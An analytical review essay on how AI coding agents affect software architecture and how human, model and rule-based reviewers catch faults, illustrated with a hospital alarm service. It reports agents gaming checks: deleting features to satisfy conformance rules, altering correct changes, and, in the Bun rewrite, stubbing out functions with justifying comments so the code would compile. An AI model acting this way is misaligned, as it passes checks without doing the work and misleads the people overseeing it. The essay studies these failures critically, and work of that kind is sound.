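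An explanation's faithfulness matters when people use the explanation to make predictions, such as how the tool will design a system for another hospital, or which decisions to reopen if the wards gain space. It often doesn't matter for approving a single design, because the hospital can check whether the wards have room, and a true reason supports the design whether or not it influenced the model.

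Some researchers want tools to record reasons before acting. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a programming assistant that asks the programmer about design decisions, keeps them in an editable record and links them to the code. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) suggests that an experimental coding agent should commit a change only if it is tied to a hypothesis formed in advance. Both ideas make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, although recording a reason early doesn't prove that it determined the code.

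### When engineers read the reasoning

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if someone reads it. Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 software engineers and students about the reasoning that coding agents display, and interviewed four of them, in *Useful but Unwieldy*. Respondents valued the reasoning for transparency and for checking the agent's work, but many found it too long, and one compared it to an agent "talking to itself". Another, a specialist in software deployment and operations, found that an agent's reasoning wasn't what he would expect from someone with his background, so he told the agent to explain its plan as if it were a specialist in his field.

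The engineers mostly ignored the reasoning when the output looked right and turned to it when they noticed an error. One said that the reasoning made his experience worse when the output was correct but became important when it wasn't. This is a sensible way to save time on code that visibly fails, but it would not have helped with the missing brake link or the assumed timeout, because both diagrams looked finished and nobody had a reason to open the explanation. An assumption like the timeout has to appear in the design itself, next to the timer it affects.

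## Does review catch the faults in a generated design?

Engineers who ignore an agent's reasoning when its output looks right are trusting themselves to notice when the output is wrong. A second language model can help by reading the design, and a program can help by checking it against architectural constraints called conformance rules. In the alarm service, one such rule might be "only the router may call the notifier". The table shows what each reviewer could do about three faults in that service.

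| Fault | A person | A second model | Conformance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway sends alarms straight to the phones | Visible in the diagram, but easy to skim past | Visible in the diagram | Certain to fail, once someone has written the rule |
| The filter waits six seconds, so alerts take 12 | Has to add up delays from several documents | Can add them up if it sees all the documents | Certain to fail, if the delays are on record |
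| A colleague holding the nurse's phone cannot open an alarm | Can find out by asking the nurses | Can guess, but somebody must confirm it | No rule exists, because nobody knew of the need |

It is hard to find experiments that plant faults in a complete generated architecture and count how many each reviewer catches. The closest evidence comes from studies of people reviewing plans, code and documents.

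### People and plausible plans

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied the closely related question of whether people can tell a sound plan from a flawed one. In the study, 248 crowd workers used an assistant built on GPT-3.5. For each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

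The researchers counted a participant's trust as well placed if she trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. When a task began with a sound plan, 75% to 97% of participants met this standard, depending on the task and group, compared with only 3% to 27% when it began with a flawed plan.

This comparison is a little unfair to the participants. The assistant carried out one of the "flawed" plans correctly 78% of the time with no human help, so trusting that plan was reasonable. A currency task gives clearer evidence. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. The unedited plan never worked, yet 80% to 89% of participants who couldn't edit it trusted it.

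Approving each action didn't help with this task, because it gave participants no way to add the missing step. Even among those who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% ended up with both exchanges. Approval helped more with the task of arranging a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the success rate on that task from 6% to 23%.

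Editing also made some good plans worse. On the three tasks that began with a perfect plan, average plan quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of five in the groups that could edit. An architect could similarly spoil a sound generated design, and a study that counts only the faults reviewers catch would leave out the faults they introduce.

Crowd workers aren't architects, and GPT-3.5 is a very old model. The experiment by He and colleagues also had no group that received the same plans from a person, so it shows that people trusted bad plans too readily, but not that they did so because a machine wrote them.

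Professional developers also let faults through. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* surveyed 116 of them in 2026.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted generated code that later revealed a subtle bug. The 99% figure means little by itself, since most developers have probably approved a colleague's buggy code at least once too. But respondents who read more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53), though they may also differ in other ways, such as experience. The most common check, used by 73%, was to run the code and look at the output, which nobody can do with a design that exists only on paper.

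Reviewing a design is harder when it looks professional. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared generated systems-engineering documents with experts' work. The two scored as very similar on an automatic measure of text similarity, but a manual comparison found that the generated documents fixed requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much. A reviewer who checks only whether a document looks like an expert's would approve these documents. In the alarm service, the unsupported estimate might be the four seconds for the notifier and the wireless network, and the whole deadline depends on that estimate.

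Length makes faults harder for reviewers to catch. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They cite earlier work which found that reviewers of such large cases may fall back on checking the presentation instead of the argument.

One careless approval can also affect later steps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a chain of agents to help with code review and describes how automation bias could undermine it. In its hypothetical example, one agent links a small change to the wrong issue and the developer approves the link, so the next agent summarises the change wrongly and another picks reviewers with the wrong expertise. The article also cites Sabouri and colleagues, who found that developers eventually keep only 52% of the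 suggestions models make. Developers do change their minds about generated code, then, but often after accepting it, when an architecture is harder to change than a few lines of code.

### Routine approval and cognitive debt

Van Heesch and colleagues call routinely clicking "yes" "fly-by approval", and compare it to dismissing cookie banners on websites. It happens when an agent asks for confirmation too often, and it is hard to avoid because more requests leave less time for each. An architect with an hour a day for approvals can spend six minutes on each of ten requests, but only 30 seconds on each of 120.

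The researchers see three ways in which cognitive debt builds up: fly-by approval, accepting a plausible decision without understanding the reasons for it, and engaging with a decision too briefly to retain the knowledge. This is their own interpretation of a remark by one participant, and they didn't measure any of the three.

Cognitive debt matters for review because a reviewer needs to understand the system to see what a change would break. Suppose an agent proposes that the alarm service's notifier keep its own copy of the staff list, to save a second. An architect who had worked through the handover problem would remember that a copy goes out of date when a nurse transfers her patients, but one who had approved the earlier design in 30 seconds might notice only that the service would be faster.

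Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" in two ways. Some mean a decline in one person's mental engagement and skills. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses it to mean the erosion of a whole team's shared understanding, and notes that the problem is older than AI, because no single developer understands all of a large system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) distinguishes it from "intent debt", the loss of written goals and reasons. A team can reduce intent debt by keeping good architecture decision records (ADRs), but its members still have to read them to understand the system.

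There is little direct evidence. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) says that studies of how well developers understand particular pieces of software remain rare. It traces one early use of the term "cognitive debt" to an experiment that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, a very different task from reviewing an architecture. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* cites a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues that supports the concern about cognitive debt in individual developers. Nobody has shown how many more faults an architect misses after a year of approving designs quickly.

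### A second model as reviewer

Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel (2026), in *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents*, compared a model-based review tool with two software architects. They chose two open-source projects from a German marketplace for municipal software, one with 266 documentation files and the other with 11 text files and some images. The architects and the tool scored each project on the same 25 statements, such as whether the documents justify the key design decisions, from 0 (disagree completely) to 4 (agree completely).

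The tool's scores differed from the architects' average by 27% for the well-documented project and 43% for the other. The tool was also more consistent across three runs on the well-documented project. Elberzhager and colleagues conclude that better documentation brings the tool's and the architects' scores closer together. That is plausible, but the two projects may also have differed in other ways.

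Even the better result isn't very good. If the percentages are shares of the four-point range, 27% is about 1.1 points. Suppose that the architects' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4. A tool that ignored the documents and always answered 2 would have an average error of:

(2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 points, or 30%

The architects' real scores may have had a different spread, so this is only a rough measure. The models, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, were also small and are now old, and the team has since replaced them. The tool saved little time, and on the larger project it took longer than the architects did, at 68 minutes compared with 60.

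For the marketplace itself, the team moved most quality checks from language models to ordinary code because the service needed stable, cheap results. The team kept the models for a few criteria that are hard to program, such as whether people are rude to each other in a project's issue tracker.

Yu and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review assurance cases using instructions built from formal versions of established review criteria. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made some comments too generic to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed to refine the output. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which don't measure the share of known faults that a model catches.

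How much of a design the model sees may matter more than which model it is. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tested ten models on documents with planted defects that spanned more than one section. Every model that could find these defects alone lost at least two thirds of that ability when several agents divided the work. In the alarm service, one agent might read that the filter waits six seconds and another that everything else takes six. Neither would find a fault, so their combined report would pass a design that misses its deadline. Giving one reviewer the whole design would remedy this.

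### When both models make the same mistake

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one missed:

chance that both miss a fault = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it when the first has

If two reviews each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If the second misses 80% of the faults that got past the first, both miss 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, which is little better than the 20% missed by one review alone.

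A model that checks a generated design is in a similar position, because the remaining faults are ones the designing model failed to avoid. If the designing model didn't know that nurses hand over their phones, another copy of it probably won't know either. Tests with planted faults can therefore overstate how well a model reviews designs, because people choose those faults, while the faults in a model's own designs come from gaps in its knowledge.

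Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, collected 980 architectural decision records from 109 open-source projects. One model judged whether the code followed each decision, and three others checked its judgement. On a sample of 305 decisions that the researchers labelled by hand, the models were right 83% to 91% of the time and found 77% to 92% of the violations. These were small open models, so current ones should do better.

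The first model and one of the checkers, Qwen3, gave almost the same answers, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. They were right 91% and 90% of the time, so if their mistakes were unrelated, they would have agreed on at most about 83% of decisions. Some of the extra agreement may come from similar training, as Su and colleagues suggest, and some decisions are harder for all the models. The checkers also saw the first model's answer and reasons before giving their own, which could have swayed them.

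Of the 92 sampled decisions that at least one model got wrong, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment. Three of the four models also often gave verdicts on decisions that couldn't be judged from the code, such as those about how the organisation works. The central alarm router is a deployment decision that can't be judged from the code, because its justification depends on the wards having no room for servers.

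Reviewing with models from different companies helps only up to a point. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs. Each bug broke a convention of the program's field. For example, aircraft maintenance falls due when either the flying hours or the number of flights reaches a limit, but the planted code waited for both. Four models from three families caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how strongly the code hinted at the convention. Five programs is a tiny sample, but it makes sense that any model would find it hard to apply a convention that appears nowhere in the code, and the simplest solution is to write the convention down.

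A participant in van Heesch and colleagues' focus group passes requirements between models to "watch them insult each other". This takes little effort and may expose careless mistakes. It would probably work better if each model generated its assessment before being shown the others'.

### Rules that a program can check

A team can often turn a written convention into a conformance rule. Tools such as ArchUnit let developers write structural rules as code and run them on every change. A rule gives the same result every time, while models often don't. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which concerns research claims rather than software, a rule-based checker found all 553 planted faults. Two model-based judges with the same evidence found 62% and 58%. Over five runs, the better judge gave a consistent verdict on only 396 of 504 cases.

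Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested what happens when a coding agent receives such a checker's findings. The test set had 25 proposed code changes containing 31 planted defects, plus five correct changes, drawn from ten open-source projects. Many of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example by making a data-handling module depend on the web interface. Each of three Claude models worked on every change ten times, five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. An agent working alone had to review the change and fix any problems, while an agent given the findings had to fix the reported violations. In the table, a repair counts only if the code compiles and keeps its feature.

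| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with checker | Deleted the feature, alone | Altered a correct change, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 runs | 16 of 25 runs |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 runs | 25 of 25 runs |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 runs | 25 of 25 runs |

In 44 of 45 runs, the models repaired defects visible in the code without help. On architecture rules, they succeeded in 37 of 135 runs without help and in 121 with the checker, before the compilation test. The largest model was no better than the medium one at working out a project's unwritten rules.

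Review comments from another AI, GitHub's Copilot, made no significant difference to the repair rate when Copilot had no custom instructions about the projects' rules. The comments also led agents to edit correct changes in 12 of 15 runs for each of the two models tested.

The agents' edits to changes that were already correct are a reason for caution about using agents as reviewers. Wynter suggests that an agent takes an instruction to fix problems as a sign that problems exist. When the agents used the checker, which reported no violations in these changes, they left all of them alone. The different instructions may explain part of this, because an agent told to fix a list of findings has nothing to do when the list is empty.

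An agent can satisfy a rule by deleting whatever breaks it. CodeAssure reports deleted files as a problem, and when Wynter turned this feature off, the number of runs with deletions rose from 7 to 19 for the small model, from 2 to 29 for the medium model and from 0 to 17 for the large one. An agent could obey "no critical alarm may pass through the filter" by deleting the filter, and then every false alarm would reach the nurses. The rules need to state what the design must keep as well as what it must avoid.

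An incomplete report can also do harm. One change broke four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, the small model fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired the whole problem every time without the checker.

Wynter is affiliated with the company that sells CodeAssure. The checker already had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, so it isn't surprising that it found all 31. Nine free tools without those rules found eight. Wynter acknowledges that this gap shows the value of knowing a project's rules, not that one checker is better than another. The defects were in small code changes, so the result may not carry over fully to whole designs.

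Someone still has to write the right rules. A program could check that the alarm service's delays add up to less than ten seconds, but not whether the wireless network takes as long as the design says. Participants in the focus group said nobody knows how to assess the quality of a set of rules and checks. Van Heesch and colleagues add that good output doesn't prove the checks are sound, since the task may have been easy or the model capable.

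### The case against human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review of code because they can now find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team informed more cheaply than people can. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on reviews, and a change often waits more than a day for one. He also argues that when people review everything an agent writes, they can't keep up and approve code that looks right, so the review causes delay without providing real assurance.

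The criticism of human review is the stronger half of this argument. It is consistent with He and colleagues' study, whose participants trusted a plan that never worked, and with van Heesch and colleagues' account of fly-by approval. Monperrus also cites 2015 research at Microsoft, which found that code reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic. But research that old can't show how people review code written by agents.

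His case for agents as the replacement is weaker. He presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence comes from benchmarks that test whether agents can fix known issues rather than notice unknown ones. He calls agents' reviews "deterministic", although the judges in *From Prose to Properties* often changed their verdicts between runs. When reviewing alone, Wynter's agents altered most of the correct changes.

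*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) also cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a model. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time, apparently because the comments redirected their attention. This supports Monperrus's doubts about the usual mixture of human and AI review, but it doesn't suggest that the model alone would have caught the serious problems.

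One objection Monperrus answers is that a model will overlook the kind of mistake it tends to make. He replies that teams can require agreement among several independent agents, use specialised models for security and train reviewers to admit uncertainty. These measures should reduce shared errors, but the agents still can't apply a convention that none of them has seen.

Another objection is that only a person can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. He replies that reviewers of individual changes seldom do this, and that design documents, ADRs and dedicated architecture reviews are better places for it. He would keep human approval for new architecture choices, high-risk changes and regulated code. His approach therefore leaves room for human review of architecture and would free up time for it.

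An ordinary code change can contain an architectural decision. Suppose an agent speeds up the alarm service by letting the gateway call the notifier directly, and labels the change a performance fix. If people no longer read such changes, nobody will review the architecture unless something triggers a review. A conformance rule that fails whenever a change connects two previously unconnected components would reliably trigger one.

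### Combining the reviewers

The evidence favours conformance rules for every constraint that somebody can state precisely, because a program applies them consistently. A model from a different family can then look for faults that no rule covers. It should see the whole design and the project's written conventions, but not the generating model's assessment of its own work. Its findings are suggestions to investigate, because agents readily report faults in correct work.

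That leaves the person with less to read and more time for the questions the other two can't answer. She decides what the rules should be, asks the nurses how they work, and checks the estimates the design depends on. It may be best for her to form her own view before reading the model's comments, so that they don't draw her towards minor problems.

A hospital could also measure how well this works by occasionally planting a known fault in a design, such as a filter that waits too long, and recording who catches it. No experiment has yet tested all three reviewers together on a generated architecture. The case for combining them relies on separate studies, mostly of code, where a missed fault is usually much easier to correct than one in an architecture.

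## What happens when coding agents set the architecture and no architect reviews it?

When a developer asks a coding agent for a feature, the agent often has to make an architectural decision before it can write any code. Suppose someone in the hospital's IT department asks for a chart of how quickly nurses respond to alarms. The agent needs somewhere to store the response times, and it might add a database to the router, since every alarm already passes through it. The chart works, so the developer accepts the change. But the router now writes to the database before it passes each alarm on, so the alarms depend on a reporting feature even though nobody at the hospital decided they should. If the database stalls, the alarms stop too.

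It isn't clear how often such decisions do harm. In open-source projects, code became more complex after teams adopted an agent, but a study of Java projects found no clear damage to their overall structure within six months. Results were worse in an experiment without human review, where agents got nearly every new feature right but often broke older ones. The best evidence for delegating these decisions to agents comes from a very large rewrite, but most of the architecture was already determined by the old program.

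### How an agent ends up choosing

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six coding tools and identified five ways in which they shape a system.

| Mechanism | What happens | Possible effect on the alarm service |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Different models write differently structured code | A new model adds components in a different style from the old ones |
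| Division of the task | An agent gives parts of the job to sub-agents, and the split becomes a boundary between modules | The router and the notifier each get their own copy of the staff list |
| Default settings | Without explicit rules, an agent falls back on what was common in its training data | The service gets a design typical of online shops |
| Templates | A starter template already includes a framework, a database and a place to run | The service runs in a distant data centre instead of the hospital |
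| Connections to other services | The tool determines how the system reaches outside services | The link to the scheduling system depends on the company that makes the tool |

According to Konrad and colleagues, agents make many architectural decisions at once, within seconds, and leave no record of their reasons. The missing record is the easiest problem to fix, because a team can tell an agent to write an architecture decision record whenever it adds a database or connects two components. Separating the decisions is harder, because someone who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a hosting arrangement together, and accepts all three by accepting the app. Konrad and colleagues also claim that almost nobody reviews such choices as architecture, but they give no figures.

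A bad architectural choice can go unnoticed when the software works. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue by adding a cache, which keeps copies of frequently used data. The project requires all database access to go through one layer, but the agent puts a database query directly into the code that answers web requests. The tests pass and the pages load faster. A reviewer who looks only at the changed lines sees an ordinary query and may not notice that it bypasses the required layer.

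*Context Before Code* (2026) describes similar problems in two real systems. Vague prompts often produced code that worked locally but left out parts of the structure. The developers had to audit the code and enforce the separation between customers' data by hand. Testing the program as a single customer would probably not have exposed the lack of separation.

### Three chatbots from three prompts

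Konrad and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a customer-service chatbot three times, with a different prompt each time.

| Request | Lines of code | Files | What the agent built around the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | A loader for the list |
| Return answers in a fixed data format and check them | 472 | 4 | A format checker, a retry mechanism and a fallback answer |
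| Search a knowledge base, look up accounts and hand over to a person | 827 | 6 | A registry of tools, a loop that calls them and a database |

The three prompts ask for different things, although Konrad and colleagues present them as one task in which only the wording changed. Only the third chatbot can look up an account or hand a customer over to a person, so much of the extra code is there to support added features. They also ran each prompt only once, so the test doesn't show how much two runs of the same prompt would differ. They acknowledge this and call the test an illustration, not proof.

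The test is more useful for showing what the agent added without being asked. None of the prompts, as the article summarises them, names a web framework or a database. The agent chose the same framework, Express, all three times, and gave the third chatbot an SQLite database. That may have been a good choice, but the team now has to secure, back up and upgrade a database. Konrad and colleagues suggest that tools preview such additions before generating the code. A team could also use a conformance rule that blocks any new database until someone reviews it.

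### Sixty changes without human review

In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 made sixty successive changes to a version of PetClinic, the veterinary clinic program that also appeared in the blind comparisons. Each change added or revised a business rule, such as how to store phone numbers. The agent started each change with no memory of the previous one and worked only from the code.

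The experiment used the frameworks Spring, where the agent could put a new rule anywhere, and OfficeFloor, where each rule was normally a new function in a chain. The agent received the bare request, a paragraph asking for well-structured code, an automatic quality check, or the formula used to score the structure. In a fifth condition, a second agent reviewed the structure of each change. Ten runs of each combination of framework and condition produced 6,000 changes.

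Sagenschneider measured how far the first four kinds of instruction moved each score:

spread = (highest average − lowest average) / mean of the averages

The share of changes that landed in a single file had a spread of 110% in Spring and 11% in OfficeFloor. In Spring, 34% of the changes went into one file with the bare request, but only 12% did with the formula. Total complexity varied little with the instructions or the framework, by 7% to 20% across all ten combinations, depending on the measure. Instructions can therefore greatly change where an agent puts code for the same task, but a framework can limit that effect.

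The tenfold difference between the frameworks is an extreme case. Across all 200 measures, the typical spread in Spring was only about 1.4 times that in OfficeFloor. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor and tested only one program in each framework, but he does report results that favor Spring. Changes in Spring were cheaper and faster on average, and a new agent reading the finished Spring code recovered slightly more of its rules.

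The tests of whether the software still worked are more worrying. The table covers the last twelve changes in each run.

| Condition | New rule works, Spring | All rules so far work, Spring | New rule works, OfficeFloor | All rules so far work, OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 100% | 27% | 98% | 33% |
| Request for good structure | 98% | 11% | 99% | 5% |
| Automatic quality check | 100% | 31% | 100% | 17% |
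| Scoring formula | 100% | 3% | 99% | 28% |
| Second agent as reviewer | 100% | 3% | 99% | 13% |

The agent almost always got the new rule right, but usually at least one earlier rule no longer worked. The scoring is strict, because a rule that breaks at the twentieth change counts against every later change until the agent repairs it. Two of the tests were ambiguous, but leaving them out raises the best result only to 39%.

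Asking for better structure usually made these results worse, and so did the second agent's review. The reviewer looked at structure, and neither agent could see the tests. An architect who reviewed only the structure might also have missed the broken rules. In a normal project, an agent could run the tests for the earlier rules and fix any it had broken, so the results reflect the lack of tests as much as the lack of an architect.

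### What happened in real projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most did so between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers compared them with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in projects that adopted Cursor − change in similar projects that did not

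The subtraction removes trends that affect all the projects, such as a general slowdown in activity, but not the effects of other changes a team makes when it adopts an agent, such as bringing in new developers.

In their first month with Cursor, projects added several times as many lines of code as usual, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high, partly because the projects got bigger. When the researchers accounted for size and speed of development, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%.

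He and colleagues also estimated that complexity slows later work, but complexity probably doesn't explain the whole loss of speed. In their model, it would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a companion study, found that agents with more autonomy also raised complexity and warnings, and that they meaningfully sped up only projects new to AI tools.

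These measures mostly concern the code inside components. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked at how components depend on one another. They counted architectural smells, which are structural patterns that tend to make a system hard to change, such as a cycle in which two components depend on each other. They compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 that did not, from six months before adoption to six months after.

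The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. The density of smells therefore fell:

density = number of smells / thousands of lines of code

A project with 100 smells in 50,000 lines has a density of 2.0 per thousand lines. If it grows by 12.8% and gains one smell, its density falls to about 1.8, even though its architecture has not improved. Larsen and Moghaddam rightly warn against reading the 6.7% fall in density they measured as an improvement.

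They are less careful with the Cursor study. They compare its 30% rise in warnings with a 29% rise in lines added per month, which they mistake for growth of the whole codebase. The comparison therefore doesn't support their conclusion that quality per line fell.

The Java result is still good news for people who want to delegate more, because it contradicts the prediction that agents quickly wreck a system's structure. But it doesn't rule out moderate damage, since the true change in the number of smells could plausibly be anywhere from an 8% fall to an 11% rise. The analysis tool also ran out of memory on some projects, mainly the largest, where architecture matters most. All the projects already had an established structure, so the result may not apply to a system that an agent designs from scratch.

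Counting smells also misses many bad decisions. For example, a direct link from the alarm service's gateway to the notifier would bypass the filter without creating a cycle, and four small components are unlikely to trigger the other smells.

Neither the Cursor study nor the Java study recorded who reviewed the agents' changes. Established projects often have maintainers who read incoming code, so the results probably describe agents under some supervision.

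### Rules written for agents

Many agents start each session with no memory of the project, so developers describe the system in an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. If the file is accurate, it is one way for an architect to influence decisions she will never see.

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked such files in 3,346 open-source projects. Only about 2% of the 41,090 references to files and folders were wrong, similar to the error rate in documentation written for people.

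Rules limiting which parts of the system may depend on each other were less reliable. Of 184 rules that a program could check, the code already broke at least 33 (18%) on the day the rule was written. For 26 of those 33, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One instruction file banned a software library that the project still used in 107 places.

Such a rule often describes the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. A new employee who noticed that the code breaks the rule could ask a colleague, but an agent may have to guess whether to follow the rule or copy the code. Ghimire and Damian recommend writing down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. In the alarm service, the rule might read: "Only the router may call the notifier. The old maintenance page still does so, and we are removing it."

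Ghimire and Damian then looked at 7,480 later code changes that could have broken one of the rules. Agents had helped with 1,728 of them, and five of those (0.29%) broke a rule, compared with nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate they would need about 54,000 changes to detect a difference of this size reliably.

New violations were therefore rare with or without an agent. But the researchers found checkable dependency rules in only 115 of the 3,346 projects. In the rest, an agent could have connected any two components without breaking a rule the study could detect.

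### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The most impressive case for delegation is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. He is not neutral, because he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

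The work took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to rewrite Bun, and in which language | Sumner |
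| Whether to replace everything at once or bit by bit | Sumner |
| What architecture the new version should have | Sumner, who kept the old one |
| How to express Zig's patterns in Rust | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of discussion |
| How long each piece of data should stay in memory | Agents proposed and reviewed the answers, and Sumner read them over |
| How to divide the code into about 100 packages | Sumner wanted the split, and agents worked out where the tangled parts should go |
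| Whether to merge the result into the main version | Sumner |

Agents wrote nearly all the code but had little freedom over its structure. The division into packages was the main exception, and even there the aim was to change as little as possible.

Sumner mostly worked on the loop, changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked the agents to get every package to compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

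Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform and he had checked that the tests were really running. He also read much of the new code alongside the old. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy. This shows that people use the new version, but not how well it works.

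Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a temporary number an agent had left in the code. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the new limit. The change had passed more than a million automatic checks. A similar leftover in the alarm service could limit how many alarms the router can queue, and the hospital might discover the limit only when too many alarms arrive at once.

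### Why a rewrite is easier to check than a new design

A rewrite comes with an answer key. For any input *x*, the new program should do what the old one does:

new program(*x*) = old program(*x*)

Bun's developers had already turned many of these answers into tests. They had written the tests in TypeScript, not Zig, so the tests worked on the new program without translation. If the hospital wanted to rewrite a working alarm service, it could replay a month of recorded signals through both versions and compare which phones rang, and when. A new service would have no old results to compare against, so someone would first have to decide which phone should ring when a nurse has handed hers to a colleague.

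An old program's years of use are also a form of validation. Its users have complained about many of the needs that nobody wrote down, and the developers have had a chance to respond. A faithful rewrite keeps the resulting improvements, but also any undiscovered mistakes. Bun's lower limit on file names exposed a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

Two programs can pass the same tests and have very different architectures. Sumner dealt with this by having the agents translate each file closely, which let him compare the two versions directly and helped developers who knew the old code find their way around the new code. An agent free to redesign Bun might have produced a system that passed every test but that nobody on the team understood.

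The rewrite also supports a broader argument for delegation. Sumner writes that until very recently, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. If agents can now reverse such a choice in 11 days, a wrong choice does much less harm, and an architect has less reason to approve it in advance. This argument is strong for decisions that exist only in code and have good tests behind them, but weaker for the alarm service's central router. An agent might rewrite the router's code in a weekend, but the hospital would still have to buy and install machines for six wards, and it could not go back and deliver an alarm that a nurse had missed.

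## Why do safety-critical fields require a person to approve the design?

A failure in a safety-critical system can injure or kill people, and an agent can't undo that harm by rewriting the code. Engineers therefore have to show that the design is safe before anyone depends on it. Standards for cars, trains and aircraft set out the evidence they need, including evidence about the tools they used.

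The rules on tools require a dependable check that is independent of the tool. Another program can sometimes provide that check, so the rules don't always require a human approver. The main reasons for requiring a person are that written requirements can be wrong and that somebody has to be accountable for the decision.

### How a car maker would classify the model

ISO 26262 covers the electrical, electronic and software systems in road vehicles. According to *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262*, the standard adapts IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, to cars. The ISO 26262 rules on software tools are in clause 11 of part 8.

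Under these rules, a company gives each tool two ratings. Tool impact (TI) depends on whether an error in the tool could lead to a violated safety requirement. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, the company may choose TI1 only if it can argue that this cannot happen. Otherwise it must choose TI2. Tool error detection (TD) depends on how confident the company is that something will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

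The two ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL) according to a table that Siemens places in clause 11.4.5 of the 2018 edition. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, part of the manual for the Reactis tool, gives the same table.

| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Does the tool need qualification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
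| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes, at the strictest level |

The numbering is confusing because a higher number means less confidence. Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the job.

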